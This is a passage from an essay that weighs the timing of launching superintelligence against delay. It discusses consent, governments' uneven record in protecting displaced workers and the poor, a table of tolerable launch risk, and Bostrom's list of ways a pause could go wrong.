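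Delay also raises a problem of consent. A 75-year-old with a fatal disease might gladly accept the risk of launching superintelligence, and a majority that votes to wait would be deciding for her. But unlike an operation, a launch would expose everyone else to the risk too, so it is reasonable to require more than her consent.

The usual standard of consent is lower for economic disruption. Nobody asked the handloom weavers whether they accepted the power loom, and democracies regularly allow changes that put some people out of work. They do so partly on the understanding that the government will support the people who lose out, but governments often have not done this.

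### Trusting governments selectively

Both critics and supporters of a fast transition often rely on governments to do one job while expecting them to fail at a similar one. Critics often say that governments could end extreme poverty and prevent millions of deaths with policies they already know, yet expect them to do little for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Optimists tend to say that governments have had decades to end poverty and haven't, yet are confident that they will share the wealth AI creates.

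The extension shows how much this matters. Suppose that other policies would raise the baseline from 40 years to 45, and that good protection would make the transition no worse than ten ordinary years. In the 60-year case, the tolerable risk is then:

| | Governments protect people in the transition | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Governments expand the other policies | 19% | 12% |
| They do not | 28% | 22% |

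A critic who trusts governments only on poverty and health gets 12 percent, while an optimist who trusts them only to protect workers gets 28 percent. Someone who trusts them on both gets 19 percent, and someone who trusts them on neither gets 22 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but much of the disagreement disappears when each side trusts governments equally on both tasks.

It is consistent to expect rich countries to help a displaced clerk in Ohio but not a farmer in South Sudan. Displaced workers in rich countries can vote there, unlike the world's poorest people, and rich countries spend about a fifth of national output on social programmes at home and about a quarter of one percent on foreign aid. This supports optimism about displaced workers in rich countries, but not about a displaced clerk in Manila, who has no vote in the country that collects the taxes on AI.

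Critics reply that governments could gradually reduce poverty and still fail people in a sudden shock. A vaccination programme that takes 20 years to reach everyone saves many lives in the meantime, but a scheme for displaced workers that started as slowly as Trade Adjustment Assistance would miss a five-year transition.

But governments would also have to manage the slowdown, and Bostrom lists many ways they could get it wrong. They might pause too early and lose public support before a pause was needed, or exempt military projects and so push the research into secret programmes. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A temporary ban could become permanent. One reader thought most of these were caricatures of what supporters of a pause want. Still, anyone who wants to slow AI because governments act slowly is relying on those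 governments to impose the slowdown quickly and then use the extra years to prepare.
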